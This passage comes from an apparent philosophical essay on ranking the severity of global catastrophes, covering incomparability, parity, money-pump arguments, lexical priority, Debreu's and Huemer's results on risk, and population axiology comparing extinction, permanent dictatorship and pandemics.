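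If staying is definitely neither better nor worse than either route, both of his choices were permissible, and it is hard to say what went wrong. If the comparison is vague instead, then on every way of making it precise, either the safe route was better than staying or staying was better than the dangerous route. So one of his choices was definitely a mistake, although there may be no fact about which.

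This argument is only as strong as the intuition that the student did something wrong, and Broome himself once thought that the student might not have. Vagueness and incomparability may also coexist, and Rabinowicz built a formal model that allows both in *Incommensurability and vagueness* (2009). The better argument for vagueness may be that it requires fewer assumptions, since everyone already accepts that words like "worse" are vague. In *Incommensurability as Vagueness* (2017), Elson defends the view without the collapsing principle, arguing that vagueness can explain most of what is puzzling about hard comparisons.

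### Chang's case for parity

Chang argues that two things can be comparable even if neither is better and they aren't equal. Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. She imagines a series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo and ends with the hopeless "Talentlessi", each slightly worse than the one before in one respect. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so the two are comparable. Chang's principle is that a small change in one respect can't make two very different things incomparable if they were comparable before. Applying it at each step back up the series implies that Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo. If neither is more creative and they aren't equally creative, a fourth relation must hold between them, which Chang calls parity.

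The same chain can connect the pandemic and the dictatorship. If the pandemic killed only 10,000 people, the dictatorship would be worse, because it would cause as many deaths, cost more and never end. Raising the pandemic's death toll by 1,000 at a time takes 9,990 steps to reach ten million. If no step makes the two outcomes incomparable, they are still comparable when the pandemic kills ten million.

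However, Chang limits her principle to cases where we compare things by weighing one respect against another. It fails if dominance is the only way to compare. At 10,000 deaths, the dictatorship is worse by dominance, but at 10,001 neither outcome dominates the other. So the chain persuades only someone who already believes we can weigh deaths against the loss of freedom, which a person who thinks the outcomes are incomparable may well deny.

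Elson raises another objection in *Heaps and Chains* (2014). Removing one grain never seems to stop a heap of sand from being a heap, yet anyone who applies this rule enough times ends up calling a single grain a heap. If "comparable" is vague, the chaining argument may go wrong in the same way. If it is precise, an opponent can say that one of the small steps does end comparability, and that Chang's principle is merely the denial of that claim.

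Chang replies that hard comparisons differ from borderline cases in how we can settle them. Someone sorting people into "bald" and "not bald" can settle a borderline case by flipping a coin. But if a panel flips a coin and records the dictatorship as worse than the pandemic, which is worse still seems open. Defenders of the view that hard comparisons are vague, including Robert Williams, say this is because we are uneasy when the stakes are high or when others might have decided differently. In her own chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's collection, Chang answers that the stakes don't matter, since a teacher who flips a coin to decide which of two very different finger paintings is more beautiful hasn't settled the question either.

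This is a good reason to doubt that vagueness in language is the whole explanation, but it doesn't establish parity, because the question would also stay open if it had an exact answer that we didn't know.

### Expected utility with several functions

Standard expected utility theory gives each outcome one number and ranks gambles by their probability-weighted average, so it assumes that any two outcomes can be compared. In 1962, the economist Robert Aumann dropped this assumption, called completeness. He showed that, under certain conditions, a single function can still match all of a person's preferences, but it also ranks pairs that the person doesn't rank.

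Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok solved this problem in 2004 with a set of functions. They kept transitivity, continuity and the independence condition, which requires that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble never changes their order. They proved that, under these conditions, one gamble is at least as good as another exactly when *every* function in the set gives the first at least as high an average as the second.

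Here are two severity functions on a scale where the infrastructure collapse scores 0 and extinction scores 1:

| Outcome | Function 1 | Function 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure collapse | 0 | 0 |
| Permanent dictatorship | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Pandemic | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Extinction | 1 | 1 |

The two functions order the dictatorship and the pandemic differently, so those outcomes are unranked. The dictatorship can also be compared with a gamble that leads to either extinction or the infrastructure collapse. Under both functions, the gamble is less severe than the dictatorship if the chance of extinction is below 2%, and more severe if it is above 6%. Between 2% and 6%, the gamble and the dictatorship are unranked, and no exact percentage makes them equally severe.

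Much of ordinary risk analysis still applies when some outcomes are incomparable. If the alternative to the dictatorship is the infrastructure collapse, halving the chance of the dictatorship is an improvement under both functions. But cutting the chance of a pandemic by one percentage point while raising the chance of the dictatorship by the same amount is an improvement under only one of them.

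Publishing a range for each outcome, such as 0.02 to 0.06 for the dictatorship, loses information. A slightly milder dictatorship might score 0.019 under one function and 0.059 under the other. The two ranges overlap almost completely, although both functions score the milder dictatorship as less severe.

The set of functions doesn't show why the pair is unranked, because each function could be one way of making a vague word precise or one preference that parity permits. The size of the set can still be informative, and Karni and Vierø have designed incentive schemes that measure how incomplete a person's preferences are.

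### The money pump against incomplete preferences

A money pump, the usual argument against circular preferences, may also work against incomplete ones. Suppose a government faces the pandemic and has no preference between it and the dictatorship, even if one of them also costs $1 billion. It might agree to face the dictatorship instead, and then agree to pay $1 billion to return to the pandemic. It never accepts something it considers worse than what it has, but it ends up facing the original pandemic with $1 billion less.

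A government that sees the second offer coming can protect itself by refusing the first. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, therefore constructs a series of four offers that is meant to work even against someone who knows the whole series in advance. With the test outcomes, it looks like this:

| Offer | If the government accepts | If it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pandemic, and it pays $1 billion | Offer 2 |
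| 2 | Pandemic, and it pays $2 billion | Offer 3 |
| 3 | Dictatorship, no payment | Offer 4 |
| 4 | Dictatorship, and it pays $1 billion | Pandemic, no payment |

The government reasons backwards from the last offer:

- At offer 4, it prefers neither option, so it might take either.
- At offer 3, refusing might therefore lead to a dictatorship with a $1 billion bill, which is worse than the free dictatorship on offer. Refusing can't lead to anything the government prefers to the free dictatorship, so it would accept.
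- At offer 2, the real choice is between the pandemic with a $2 billion bill and the free dictatorship. It prefers neither, so it might take either.
- At offer 1, refusing might lead to the pandemic with a $2 billion bill and can't lead to anything it prefers to the pandemic with a $1 billion bill. So it accepts.

It has now paid $1 billion for a pandemic that it could have faced for free by refusing every offer.

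This reasoning assumes that only the options still available should matter at each step. *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) rejects this assumption. An agent can instead make it a rule never to choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down. At offer 4, the government has turned down a free dictatorship, so it won't pay for one. At offer 2, it has turned down the pandemic at $1 billion, so it won't take the pandemic at $2 billion. It can safely refuse all four offers.

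Gustafsson considers this reasoning a sunk-cost fallacy, because the free dictatorship is gone by offer 4 and so shouldn't affect the choice. But the rule only decides between two options that the government doesn't rank, and avoiding a pointless loss is a sensible way to decide. The objection would be strong if the rule made the government choose an option it considered worse.

Even a successful money-pump argument would show only that a rational government needs complete *preferences*. One government could protect itself by always treating the dictatorship as worse, and another by always treating the pandemic as worse, but this would not show that either ranking is correct.

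### Hare's two boxes

*Take the sugar* (Hare 2010) describes a choice between two closed boxes. Each contains a prize, such as a holiday voucher, and you can't rank the two prizes. A fair coin determined which prize went in which box, and someone then added a dollar to one of the boxes. People who accept incomplete preferences disagree about whether rationality requires you to take the box with the dollar.

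The same puzzle arises for two policies if a coin determines which catastrophe each would lead to:

| Coin | Policy L | Policy R |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | Pandemic with 1,000 fewer deaths | Dictatorship |
| Tails | Dictatorship with 1,000 fewer deaths | Pandemic |

Both policies carry a 50% chance of each catastrophe, and L saves 1,000 people either way, so L seems clearly better. But if the government learns that the coin landed heads, it has to compare the slightly milder pandemic with the dictatorship, and it prefers neither. The same is true for tails. The government knows in advance that it would have no preference once it learned the result, so why should it prefer L now?

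Hare thinks rationality requires taking the dollar, and Ralf Bader agrees. Miriam Schoenfield and others think either choice is rational. A set of utility functions supports Hare. R's average severity is 0.03 on function 1 and 0.05 on function 2, and L's is slightly lower on both. Anyone who thinks choosing R is just as reasonable has to reject the rule that rationality requires the option all the functions favor.

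Doody's *Hard Choices Made Harder* (2022) argues that no plausible decision theory for incomplete preferences can satisfy both a dominance principle and transitivity. Whether L is better may also depend on why the outcomes are unranked. If the ranking is vague, L is better on every way of making it precise, and is therefore definitely better. In another chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's collection, Rabinowicz argues that L can also be better if the outcomes are on a par, but leaves the question open for outcomes that are truly incomparable.

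The puzzle matters for risk assessment because governments usually choose between policies before they know which catastrophe each would prevent. If Hare is right, they can sometimes rank the policies without ranking the catastrophes.

### What each explanation means for a severity scale

If two outcomes seem incomparable only because we don't know which is worse, there is a correct order, and people who build severity scales should publish their uncertainty and do more research. But some of this ignorance may be permanent. Timothy Williamson, for example, thinks that even "bald" has an exact cut-off that nobody can discover. If "worse" is like this, a complete ordering exists but research can't reveal all of it.

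If the problem is vagueness, the boundaries between tiers are fuzzy, and a ranking may use any precise cut-off within the fuzzy range, but it should apply the same choice throughout. The Delphi table breaks this rule by using two prices per death. Each might be acceptable by itself, but using both can produce a ranking that no single price supports.

Two outcomes on a par can share a tier, but that doesn't make them equally bad. If one were slightly milder, the two could still be on a par. On Rabinowicz's account of parity, people may also prefer either one, so two careful panels could rank them in opposite orders without either making a mistake.

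If the two outcomes are incomparable, no scale can correctly rank them against each other. If a scale puts both in the same tier, readers can conclude only that each is bad enough to be there. The scale could still rank extinction above both, and a pandemic with ten million deaths above an otherwise identical one with nine million.

Any of these explanations could account for experts' disagreement about the pandemic and the dictatorship, so ratings alone can't show which one applies. It would help to also ask experts whether 1,000 fewer pandemic deaths would change their answer. Experts who gave both outcomes the same rating because they consider them exactly equal should say yes, so those who say no have a different reason for the tie.

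## The view that some catastrophes outweigh any number of lesser ones

Some people think no number of pandemic deaths would be as bad as a permanent dictatorship. On their view, permanently losing the future is worse than any disaster from which humanity recovers, whatever the death toll. Permanent loss then has lexical priority over deaths, much as a dictionary sorts words by their first letter before their later ones.

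A lexical ranking of four of the test outcomes could look first at whether humanity ever recovers, and use deaths only to break ties:

| Rank | Outcome | Does humanity recover? | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (worst) | Extinction | No | Everyone |
| 2 | Permanent dictatorship | No | 10,000 |
| 3 | Pandemic | Yes | 10 million |
| 4 | Infrastructure collapse | Yes | 100,000 |

This ranking is complete and transitive. Saving 1,000 of the pandemic's victims doesn't change it, because the dictatorship was already worse. People who accept the ranking agree that these catastrophes can be placed in a single order of severity, but deny that any number of deaths is as bad as a lost future. The ranking also satisfies all of Arrow's conditions except non-dictatorship, since recovery decides the order whenever two outcomes differ on it.

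### Strong and weak superiority

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015), in *Value Superiority*, define two versions of the idea that some things outrank any amount of others. They write about goods, but the definitions also work for harms if "superior" means "more severe":

- Strong superiority: one case of harm A is worse than any number of cases of harm B.
- Weak superiority: some number of cases of A is worse than any number of cases of B.

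Suppose enough headaches would be worse than one broken leg, but no number of headaches would be as bad as a million broken legs. Broken legs are then weakly superior to headaches, because enough of them would be worse than any number of headaches, but not strongly superior, because a single broken leg would not be. In 1986, James Griffin called strong superiority "trumping" and weak superiority "discontinuity".

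People who reject both relations hold the Archimedean view that, for any amount of the greater harm, some amount of the lesser harm is at least as bad. The name comes from a property of numbers. If you add any positive number to itself enough times, the total exceeds any other number you choose.

A lexical ranking always makes the higher-priority harm strongly superior, but a harm can be strongly superior without a lexical ranking. Knutsson (2016) describes goods and bads whose value approaches a limit as their amount grows. If the total badness of headaches can never reach 100, and one case of torture has a badness of 120, then torture is worse than any number of headaches even though both are on the same numerical scale.

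### When a single score is impossible

A single score can reproduce the ranking in the table. An outcome gets 1 point if humanity never recovers and 0 if it does, plus *d*/(*d* + 1), where *d* is the number of deaths in millions. This fraction is always less than 1, so no number of deaths can outweigh the point for never recovering. Extinction scores just under 2, the dictatorship about 1.01, the pandemic 0.91 and the collapse 0.09.

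The formula works because recovery has only two possible values. In 1954 the economist Gérard Debreu proved that no such score exists if both criteria can take any value on a continuous scale. Suppose each outcome is a pair (*x*, *y*), where *x* is the share of humanity's future lost for good and *y* is the temporary harm, both from 0 to 1. An outcome with a higher *x* is always worse, and *y* matters only when *x* is the same. Suppose also, for the sake of argument, that some function *s* gives each pair a single number, higher for worse outcomes.

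1. For any *x*, the outcome (*x*, 1) is worse than (*x*, 0), so *s*(*x*, 1) is greater than *s*(*x*, 0). There is a gap between these two scores.
2. For any larger share *x′*, even (*x′*, 0) is worse than (*x*, 1). The whole gap for *x′* therefore lies above the gap for *x*, and the two don't overlap.
3. Every gap between two numbers contains a fraction, meaning one whole number divided by another. Pick one fraction from each gap. Since the gaps don't overlap, each *x* gets a different fraction.
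4. Every real number from 0 to 1 now has a fraction of its own. But Georg Cantor had proved that this is impossible. Fractions can go in a list that eventually reaches each of them, while any list of the real numbers from 0 to 1 leaves some out.

So *s* can't exist. There are too many values of *x* for each to have its own stretch of the number line.

This matters less in practice than it may seem. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz note that a single score exists whenever outcomes can be sorted into a countable number of groups (groups that could be listed one after another), with the outcomes in each group equally good. Any real risk register has a finite number of levels, so it meets this condition.

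The score above ranks the dictatorship as worse than any pandemic when both are certain, but when the score is averaged over probabilities, a certain pandemic can outweigh a substantial chance of the dictatorship. For example, a 10% chance of the dictatorship averages about 0.1, far below the 0.91 of a certain pandemic.

### Hausner's lists of numbers

Melvin Hausner extended lexical priority to gambles, also in 1954. Standard expected utility theory includes an axiom called continuity. If A is milder than B and B is milder than C, continuity requires that some gamble between A and C is exactly as bad as B. Scoring the dictatorship by a gamble between infrastructure collapse and extinction relied on this axiom.

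Lexical priority violates continuity because no probability makes a gamble between the infrastructure collapse and the dictatorship exactly as bad as the pandemic. If the gamble carries any chance of the dictatorship, even one in a trillion, it is worse than the pandemic, and otherwise it is milder.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) applies Hausner's work to the goals of AI systems and summarises the result: without continuity, utilities become lexicographically ordered vectors, which are lists of numbers compared one entry at a time. To compare two gambles, we take the expected value of each entry, then compare the first entries, moving to the next only if they are equal. Suppose the first entry is the chance of permanent loss and the second is the expected number of deaths. A 10% chance of the dictatorship is then (0.1, 1,000), and a certain pandemic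 is (0, 10 million). The 10% chance of the dictatorship is worse because 0.1 is more than 0.

McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2017), in *Representation of strongly independent preorders by vector-valued functions*, prove that a collection of lexically ordered lists can represent the ranking when completeness is dropped as well. Someone could therefore give permanent loss priority over deaths and still leave two kinds of permanent loss unranked against each other.

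It might seem reasonable to keep continuity for everyday risks and give it up only for catastrophes. In 2001, Temkin argued that this is unstable: a transitive ranking that lets chances of small gains compensate for risks of small losses must also let them compensate for risks of huge losses. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2005), in *Value and Unacceptable Risk*, found a flaw in the argument but showed that a better proof is possible. (The proof also assumes that we can swap equally good options for each other inside a gamble.)

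### Why people hold lexical views

Derek Parfit imagined choosing between a century of life at an extremely high quality and an endless life whose only pleasures are "muzak and potatoes". Every day of the endless life would be worth living, but Parfit thought that no number of such days could be as good as the century. Griffin similarly thought that fifty years with love, understanding and achievement are better than any number of years that are barely worth living.

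Parfit wanted to avoid what he called the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any population of people with wonderful lives, a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living is better. This follows if the value of a population is the total welfare of its members. Lexical priority for the best things in life avoids the conclusion, and Parfit still defended that kind of priority in a 2016 paper.

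Other philosophers start from suffering. Knutsson finds it plausible that the most extreme torture outweighs any amount of mild discomfort. He also finds it plausible that no amount of good can counterbalance some forms of torture. Jamie Mayerfeld similarly claimed in 1999 that lifelong bliss for any number of people can't make up for another person's lifelong torture.

These views support different severity scales. If avoiding extreme suffering comes first, mass suffering is worse than extinction because extinction ends suffering, whereas extinction is worse if survival comes first. Both rankings can be complete, and the formal idea of lexical priority gives no reason to prefer either.

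Critics such as John Broome and Alastair Norcross reply that we shouldn't trust our intuitions about very large numbers. A trillion headaches may seem about as bad as a million because we can't picture either. Parfit answered that we don't need to picture the numbers to understand the claim that no number would be enough. That is true, but it only shows that the claim makes sense. To test whether the claim is right, we can break the comparison into smaller steps, so that we never have to judge a huge difference in quality at once.

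### The sequence argument

Start with one person who suffers a year of torture. Next, imagine a thousand people who each suffer something very slightly milder, then a million people who suffer something slightly milder again. After a hundred such steps, 10^300 people each have a mild headache. Three claims about this chain are attractive, but they can't all be true:

- No number of mild headaches is as bad as a year of torture.
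- For any number of cases of one harm in the chain, some larger number of cases of the next, slightly milder harm is worse.
- "Worse than" is transitive.

The last two claims together imply that enough headaches are worse than the torture. Temkin used a chain like this in 1996 to argue against transitivity. Norcross instead accepts that enough headaches can outweigh even a death. Defenders of lexical priority must reject the claim about neighbouring harms.

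Arrhenius and Rabinowicz prove that if the ranking is complete and transitive, some harm in the chain must be weakly superior to its neighbour. In terms of harms, suppose some amount of torture is worse than any number of headaches, and a chain of slightly milder harms leads from torture to headaches. Somewhere in the chain is the first harm that can't match that amount of torture, however many people suffer it. Some number of cases of the harm just before it can match the torture, so that number is worse than any number of cases of the milder harm. This makes the harm just before it weakly superior to the milder one.

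The break becomes sharper if we also assume independence, which means that whether one harm is at least as bad as another doesn't depend on what other harms occur alongside them. Suppose a million cases of the milder harm are at least as bad as one case of its neighbour. By independence, two million are at least as bad as two, three million are at least as bad as three, and so on without limit. The neighbour is then not weakly superior. So if the neighbour is weakly superior, it must also be strongly superior, and a single case of it is worse than any number of cases of the milder harm, even though the milder harm is almost exactly as bad.

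The view that some harms outweigh any number of lesser ones is hard to believe about pain. One person's agony doesn't seem worse than slightly less intense agony suffered by everyone on Earth.

### Where the break could be

A defender of lexical priority can soften the break by giving up independence. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz illustrate this with three goods, which here become three harms that score 5, 3 and 2 for the first victim. Each further victim of the same harm adds half as much as the one before, so the totals stay below 10, 6 and 4. One victim of the worst harm outranks any number of victims of the mildest, since 5 is more than 4. But three victims of the middle harm score 5.25, enough to outrank one victim of the worst, and three victims of the mildest score 3.5, enough to outrank one victim of the middle harm. No harm is strongly superior to the next. (Weak superiority remains,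 because two victims of the worst harm score 7.5, which the middle harm can never reach.)

The drawback is that a victim's suffering counts for less because other people suffer too. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, doubt that extra years of bad life become less bad as they accumulate, and the same doubt seems to apply to extra victims.

*Lexical views without abrupt breaks* (Vinding 2020) gives examples that make the idea more appealing. Perhaps enough stubbed toes would be worse than one second of torment, but no number would be worse than three seconds. Or perhaps enough stubbed toes could outweigh a single method of torture, but not three methods used on one person at once, because the combination makes the suffering unbearable. This is plausible when the suffering builds up in one person, but less so when the three seconds are divided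 among three people who never meet, because no one then endures more than one second.

Other defenders accept a sharp break and place it where something important changes. Justin Klocksiem puts it between discomfort and real pain. Erik Carlson, writing about goods, argues that a very good life needs many different things, such as friendship, freedom and knowledge. So adding a new kind of good may greatly improve a life even if the factual change is small.

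This reply works better for extinction than for pain. In a series of disasters that each kill one more person, there is a point at which too few people remain for humanity to recover. That extra death also ends humanity's future, so the disaster is much worse than the one before it. But we can make the loss of the future gradual as well. Humanity could end today, or in a day, or in two days, and so on for a billion years. If an immediate end is worse than any number of temporary disasters but an end in the very distant future is not, then somewhere in this series there must be an end that is worse than any number of temporary disasters, while an end one day later is not.

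### Vagueness and incomparability again

Perhaps the chain has a break, but the break has no precise location because "worse" is vague. Thomas (2021), in *Are Spectrum Arguments Defused by Vagueness?*, argues that vagueness may often be the most natural diagnosis of such chains. Alternatively, enough cases of one harm in the chain may be incomparable with the slightly worse harm before it.

Handfield and Rabinowicz (2018), in *Incommensurability and vagueness in spectrum arguments*, find that both replies succeed formally, but only by relying on unusual forms of vagueness or incomparability, which they call radical. Thornley, in *A Dilemma for Lexical and Archimedean Views in Population Axiology*, explains what is unusual about radical incomparability. Suppose two jobs are identical except that one requires an extra minute of work each week. The longer job is worse if the pay is equal. A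 pay rise might make the two incomparable, and a large enough rise would make the longer job better.

Under radical incomparability, adding victims to the milder harm can take it from less bad than the graver harm to incomparable with it, but no number of victims makes it worse than the graver harm. This is more extreme than the case of the pandemic and the dictatorship, where the two are incomparable over a range of death tolls but a high enough toll could still make the pandemic worse.

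Even if "worse" is vague, on every precise meaning of it some harm in the chain outranks any number of cases of its slightly milder neighbour. Vagueness only makes it unclear which harm this is. Handfield and Rabinowicz think this is still counterintuitive. Their objection seems right for pain, though a vague break is easier to accept than a precise one because nobody has to defend a particular point in the chain.

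Parfit's late work suggests another reply, which Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021) develop. Some steps in a chain may lead to an outcome that is only *almost* better than the one before. "Almost better" isn't transitive, so a long series of such steps doesn't have to end with something better than the start. This reply still requires some neighbouring outcomes to be incomparable, but it explains why each step looks convincing.

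### Thornley's dilemma for both sides

The sequence argument seems to support Archimedean views, on which enough of a lesser harm always outweighs a greater one. Thornley argues that these views face the same problem, because nearly all their defenders think that some lives are good and others bad.

Archimedean views also imply a sharp break between near-identical lives, if the ranking is complete and what happens to some people doesn't affect how we compare outcomes for others. Suppose we start with a long, turbulent life whose joys just outweigh its miseries, and add one second of pain at a time until the life is bad overall. At some step, the life goes from good to not good. Any number of lives like the one just before that step is better than any number like the one just after it, although the two lives differ by only one second of pain.

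An Archimedean can avoid the break by giving up completeness, the claim that any two populations can be ranked, but the resulting gaps in the ranking are very wide. For any wonderful population and any terrible one, there must be a third that is not worse than the wonderful one and not better than the terrible one.

Thornley shows that a sharp break between near-identical cases isn't enough by itself to refute a theory, but goes a little too far in concluding that the sequence argument gives little reason to prefer Archimedean views. Both Archimedean and lexical views have a break at zero, where no number of neutral or bad lives is better than a good life. That break is unsurprising, since adding more neutral or bad lives doesn't improve anything. Lexical views add a second break, among lives that are all good or harms that are all bad, and this is the one that needs defending.

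### Lexical priority and small risks

A decision-maker rarely chooses between certain outcomes. Suppose a government can afford only one of two programmes:

| Programme | Remaining chance of extinction | Pandemic deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent a certain pandemic | 1 in a billion | None |
| Reduce the risk of extinction | 0.9 in a billion | 10 million |

If extinction has lexical priority, Hausner's method ranks the second programme higher, though it cuts the risk of extinction by only one in ten billion. With eight billion people alive, that cut saves 0.8 of a life on average, while choosing the programme means ten million people will certainly die. Many would find this ranking absurd, even counting future people.

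Deaths would also hardly ever affect a decision. The government would consider them only when policies tied on the first entry, and that would almost never happen, because almost any policy changes the chance of extinction by some minute amount.

Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, raise a related problem for absolute moral rules. In their example, a skier threatens several people's lives, and we don't know whether the threat is intentional. If it is always wrong to kill someone who threatens others unintentionally, how sure must we be that the skier is acting intentionally before we may shoot? Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, extends the problem to all lexical views and finds three possible answers.

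**Any risk counts.** This answer implies that we should let the pandemic happen. Huemer applies it to Parfit's claim that the best things in life, such as great art, outrank any quantity of lesser goods. Paying almost anyone to paint has some chance of producing a masterpiece, so all charitable money would have to go to art and none to people whose lives are barely worth living.

If lexical priority applied only to catastrophes that were certain to happen, a government could ignore a 99.9% chance of extinction when the lesser benefits were large enough. Nothing is ever completely certain, so lexical priority would have no effect on decisions.

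**Risks count above a cut-off.** On this version of the view, large enough benefits can justify a risk of extinction only if its probability is below some cut-off *p*, say one in a million. If two projects with great benefits each carry an independent extinction risk of 0.6*p*, each is acceptable whether or not the other goes ahead. But together they carry a risk of almost 1.2*p*, so the rule forbids doing both. Huemer finds this paradoxical, because two acts that are each right regardless of the other should not be wrong in combination.

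OpenAI's halt to development at Critical is also a cut-off, but it depends on a model's capability, not on a probability of disaster.

### Attempts to repair the cut-off

One repair is to apply the cut-off to the total risk from a series of acts, so that the second project would no longer be acceptable after the first. Huemer replies with an example about criminal trials. Suppose a country must never exceed some risk of punishing an innocent person, and its courts convict only when the chance of innocence is below a thousandth of that limit. After enough convictions, the total risk would still exceed the limit, so the country would have to stop punishing anyone.

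It is also unclear whose acts count toward the total. If everyone's acts count, one company's projects could use up the allowance and leave none for its competitors. If each company counts only its own acts, ten companies could each impose a risk of 0.6*p*, for a total of nearly 6*p*.

Another repair is to limit the risk to any one *person*. This helps with trials, because each defendant faces only a small risk of wrongful punishment. It doesn't help with extinction, because both projects endanger the same people. Huemer shows that a limit per person can also forbid one act while permitting a much worse one. With a limit of 10%, a soldier may not shoot a man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian, but may let a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million civilians, because each resident faces a risk of only 10%.

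Martin Smith, in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, adds new elements to decision theory to model lexical priority without any of these problems. Huemer prefers to give up lexical priority. If every harm has a finite weight, we can multiply each harm's weight by its probability and compare the results. Extinction could still count for vastly more than a pandemic, but a small enough risk of extinction would not.

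### Tiny probabilities without lexical priority

Finite weights can still lead to the troubling verdict about the pandemic. If extinction counts as the loss of 10^18 lives, reducing its probability by one in ten billion is worth 100 million lives, ten times as many as the pandemic kills. The verdict now depends on the numbers, though. A reduction a hundred times smaller would be worth one million lives, and the government should then prevent the pandemic. But for any reduction in probability, a large enough loss would make the reduction worth more than preventing the pandemic.

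Beckstead and Thomas show how general this problem is. In their story, you are dying and have a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you ten years with a probability of 99.9%. He then keeps offering trades, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Every trade looks good, but after 50,000 of them you have a ticket for 10^50,000 years that works with a probability of less than one in 10^21, and you will almost certainly die that night.

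There are only three ways to respond:

- Accept every trade, and so give up a sure benefit for a minute chance of a vast one. Beckstead and Thomas call this recklessness.
- Refuse some trade, although it offers a vastly larger benefit for a slightly lower probability. They call this timidity.
- Deny that "better than" is transitive.

For harms, a reckless theory likewise recommends many years of certain suffering over a tiny chance of enough additional years of suffering. Multiplying probabilities by values is reckless if there is no limit to how bad an outcome can be. Beckstead and Thomas also argue that reckless theories rank any chance of an infinite benefit above every guaranteed finite one. If extinction were infinitely bad, a reckless theory would therefore treat it much as a lexical view does.

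An upper limit on badness avoids recklessness but leads to timidity. The score *d*/(*d* + 1), where *d* is deaths in millions, has such a limit because it always stays below 1. A pandemic certain to kill ten million people scores 0.91. A 90% chance of a billion deaths scores just under 0.9, so it ranks as less bad, even though it means 900 million deaths on average. Making the score level off more slowly would only move the problem to larger death tolls.

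## Ranking extinction, permanent dictatorship and mass suffering

*Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each is worse than the one before. Parfit believed most people see the greater difference between peace and the first war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater".

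Parfit's reason was that almost all of human history may still be to come, since the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. He expected two very different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians would mind the loss of so much happiness. The other group cares little about total happiness but a great deal about science, art and progress towards a just world, and would expect the highest achievements in these to come in later centuries.

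A permanent dictatorship could also destroy much of that future. People who care most about justice might think it nearly as bad as extinction, while utilitarians would judge it by how well people lived under it. During the Cold War, people debated a similar question, whether it was better to be "red" than "dead". McMahan (1986) considered that question too narrow, partly because it left out future generations.

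Some invented numbers can illustrate the disagreement. Suppose a trillion people will live after us if humanity survives. On a scale where only lives above 0 are worth living, each of their lives is worth 50 in a free future and 5 under dictatorship. Each of the 8 billion people alive today would lose 40 units by dying.

- The pandemic, with ten million deaths, costs 400 million units.
- Extinction costs 320 billion units if only existing people count, or 800 times as much as the pandemic.
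- Extinction costs about 50.3 trillion units if future good lives count too, or about 126,000 times as much as the pandemic.

Parfit's comparison changes in the same way. The first war causes a loss of about 317 billion units, and killing the last 1% of people adds only 3 billion if nobody else counts. If future people count, and the survivors of the first war would recover fully, killing the last 1% causes a loss about 158 times as large as the first war does. Someone can therefore reject Parfit's answer without misjudging any facts, by denying that it is a loss when people are never born. Population axiologies, which rank outcomes that differ in who exists or how many people exist, disagree about whether it is a loss.

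### Adding up every life

On the total view, an outcome is better if it has a greater sum of well-being across everyone who ever lives. The trillion future lives add 50 trillion units of well-being in the free future and 5 trillion under dictatorship. Extinction adds none, so it is worse than dictatorship. The main argument for this view is that lives worth living are good, and that more of a good thing is generally better.

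The main drawback of the total view is that it implies the Repugnant Conclusion, that a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller one whose lives are very good. In this example, a dictatorship over 11 trillion people would be worth 55 trillion units. On the total view, that would be better than freedom for one trillion people, so the dictatorship wouldn't be a catastrophe.

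Critical-level views avoid this by subtracting a fixed amount from the value of each life. With a critical level of 10, a life in the free future counts as 40 and a life under dictatorship as minus 5. The dictatorship's total is then minus 5 trillion, which is worse than extinction even after we count the 320 billion units that people now alive would lose by dying. The ranking reverses at a critical level of 5.32, if we ignore the dictatorship's harm to people now alive. It is hard to see how evidence could settle whether the right level is 5 or 6.

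These views have their own unpleasant implication, that adding miserable lives can be better than adding lives worth living. Greaves calls this the Sadistic Conclusion in *Population axiology*. Suppose the alternative to the dictatorship is a future of 100 billion people whose lives are worth minus 20 each. With a critical level of 10, each life counts as minus 30, for a total of minus 3 trillion. This is better than the dictatorship's minus 5 trillion, even though everyone under the dictatorship has a life worth living and none of the 100 billion do. Lowering the critical level reduces this problem but brings back something close to the Repugnant Conclusion.

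The average view ranks outcomes by the average well-being of everyone who ever lives. If people so far have averaged more than 5, a trillion lives at 5 would lower the average, so the dictatorship would be worse than extinction. Tarsney and Thomas (2020) show in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* that if there is a large enough population that our choices cannot affect, many views that don't simply add up the value of lives behave like views that do. For example, the average view then resembles a critical-level view whose level is that population's average well-being.

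On another version, extinction and the dictatorship cannot be ranked. *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology* discusses views with a critical range instead of a single level. Adding a life within the range makes the new population incomparable with the old one. If the range runs from 0 to 10, a trillion lives at 5 are incomparable with no lives at all. Extinction would still be worse than a free future and better than a future of miserable lives.

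### Leaving out people who might never exist

In 1973, the philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that we favour making people happy but are "neutral about making happy people". Views that try to capture this idea are called person-affecting. They appeal mainly because they explain why a couple seem to have no moral reason to have a happy child for that child's sake.

Neutrality can't mean that an extra life leaves the world exactly as good as before. John Broome pointed out that the same person could live well or badly. If adding her at a welfare level of 50 and adding her at a level of 5 were each exactly as good as not adding her, they would be as good as each other, which is absurd.

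Other person-affecting views therefore count only some people. Presentists count only those alive now, which gives the figure of 800 pandemics for extinction. On this view, though, a dictatorship is bad only for people alive when we assess it, and mass suffering that begins in two centuries isn't bad at all. Greaves gives the example of two futures with the same number of people, none of them yet born. Everyone is blissful in one future and in hell in the other, but presentists have to say that the two are equally good.

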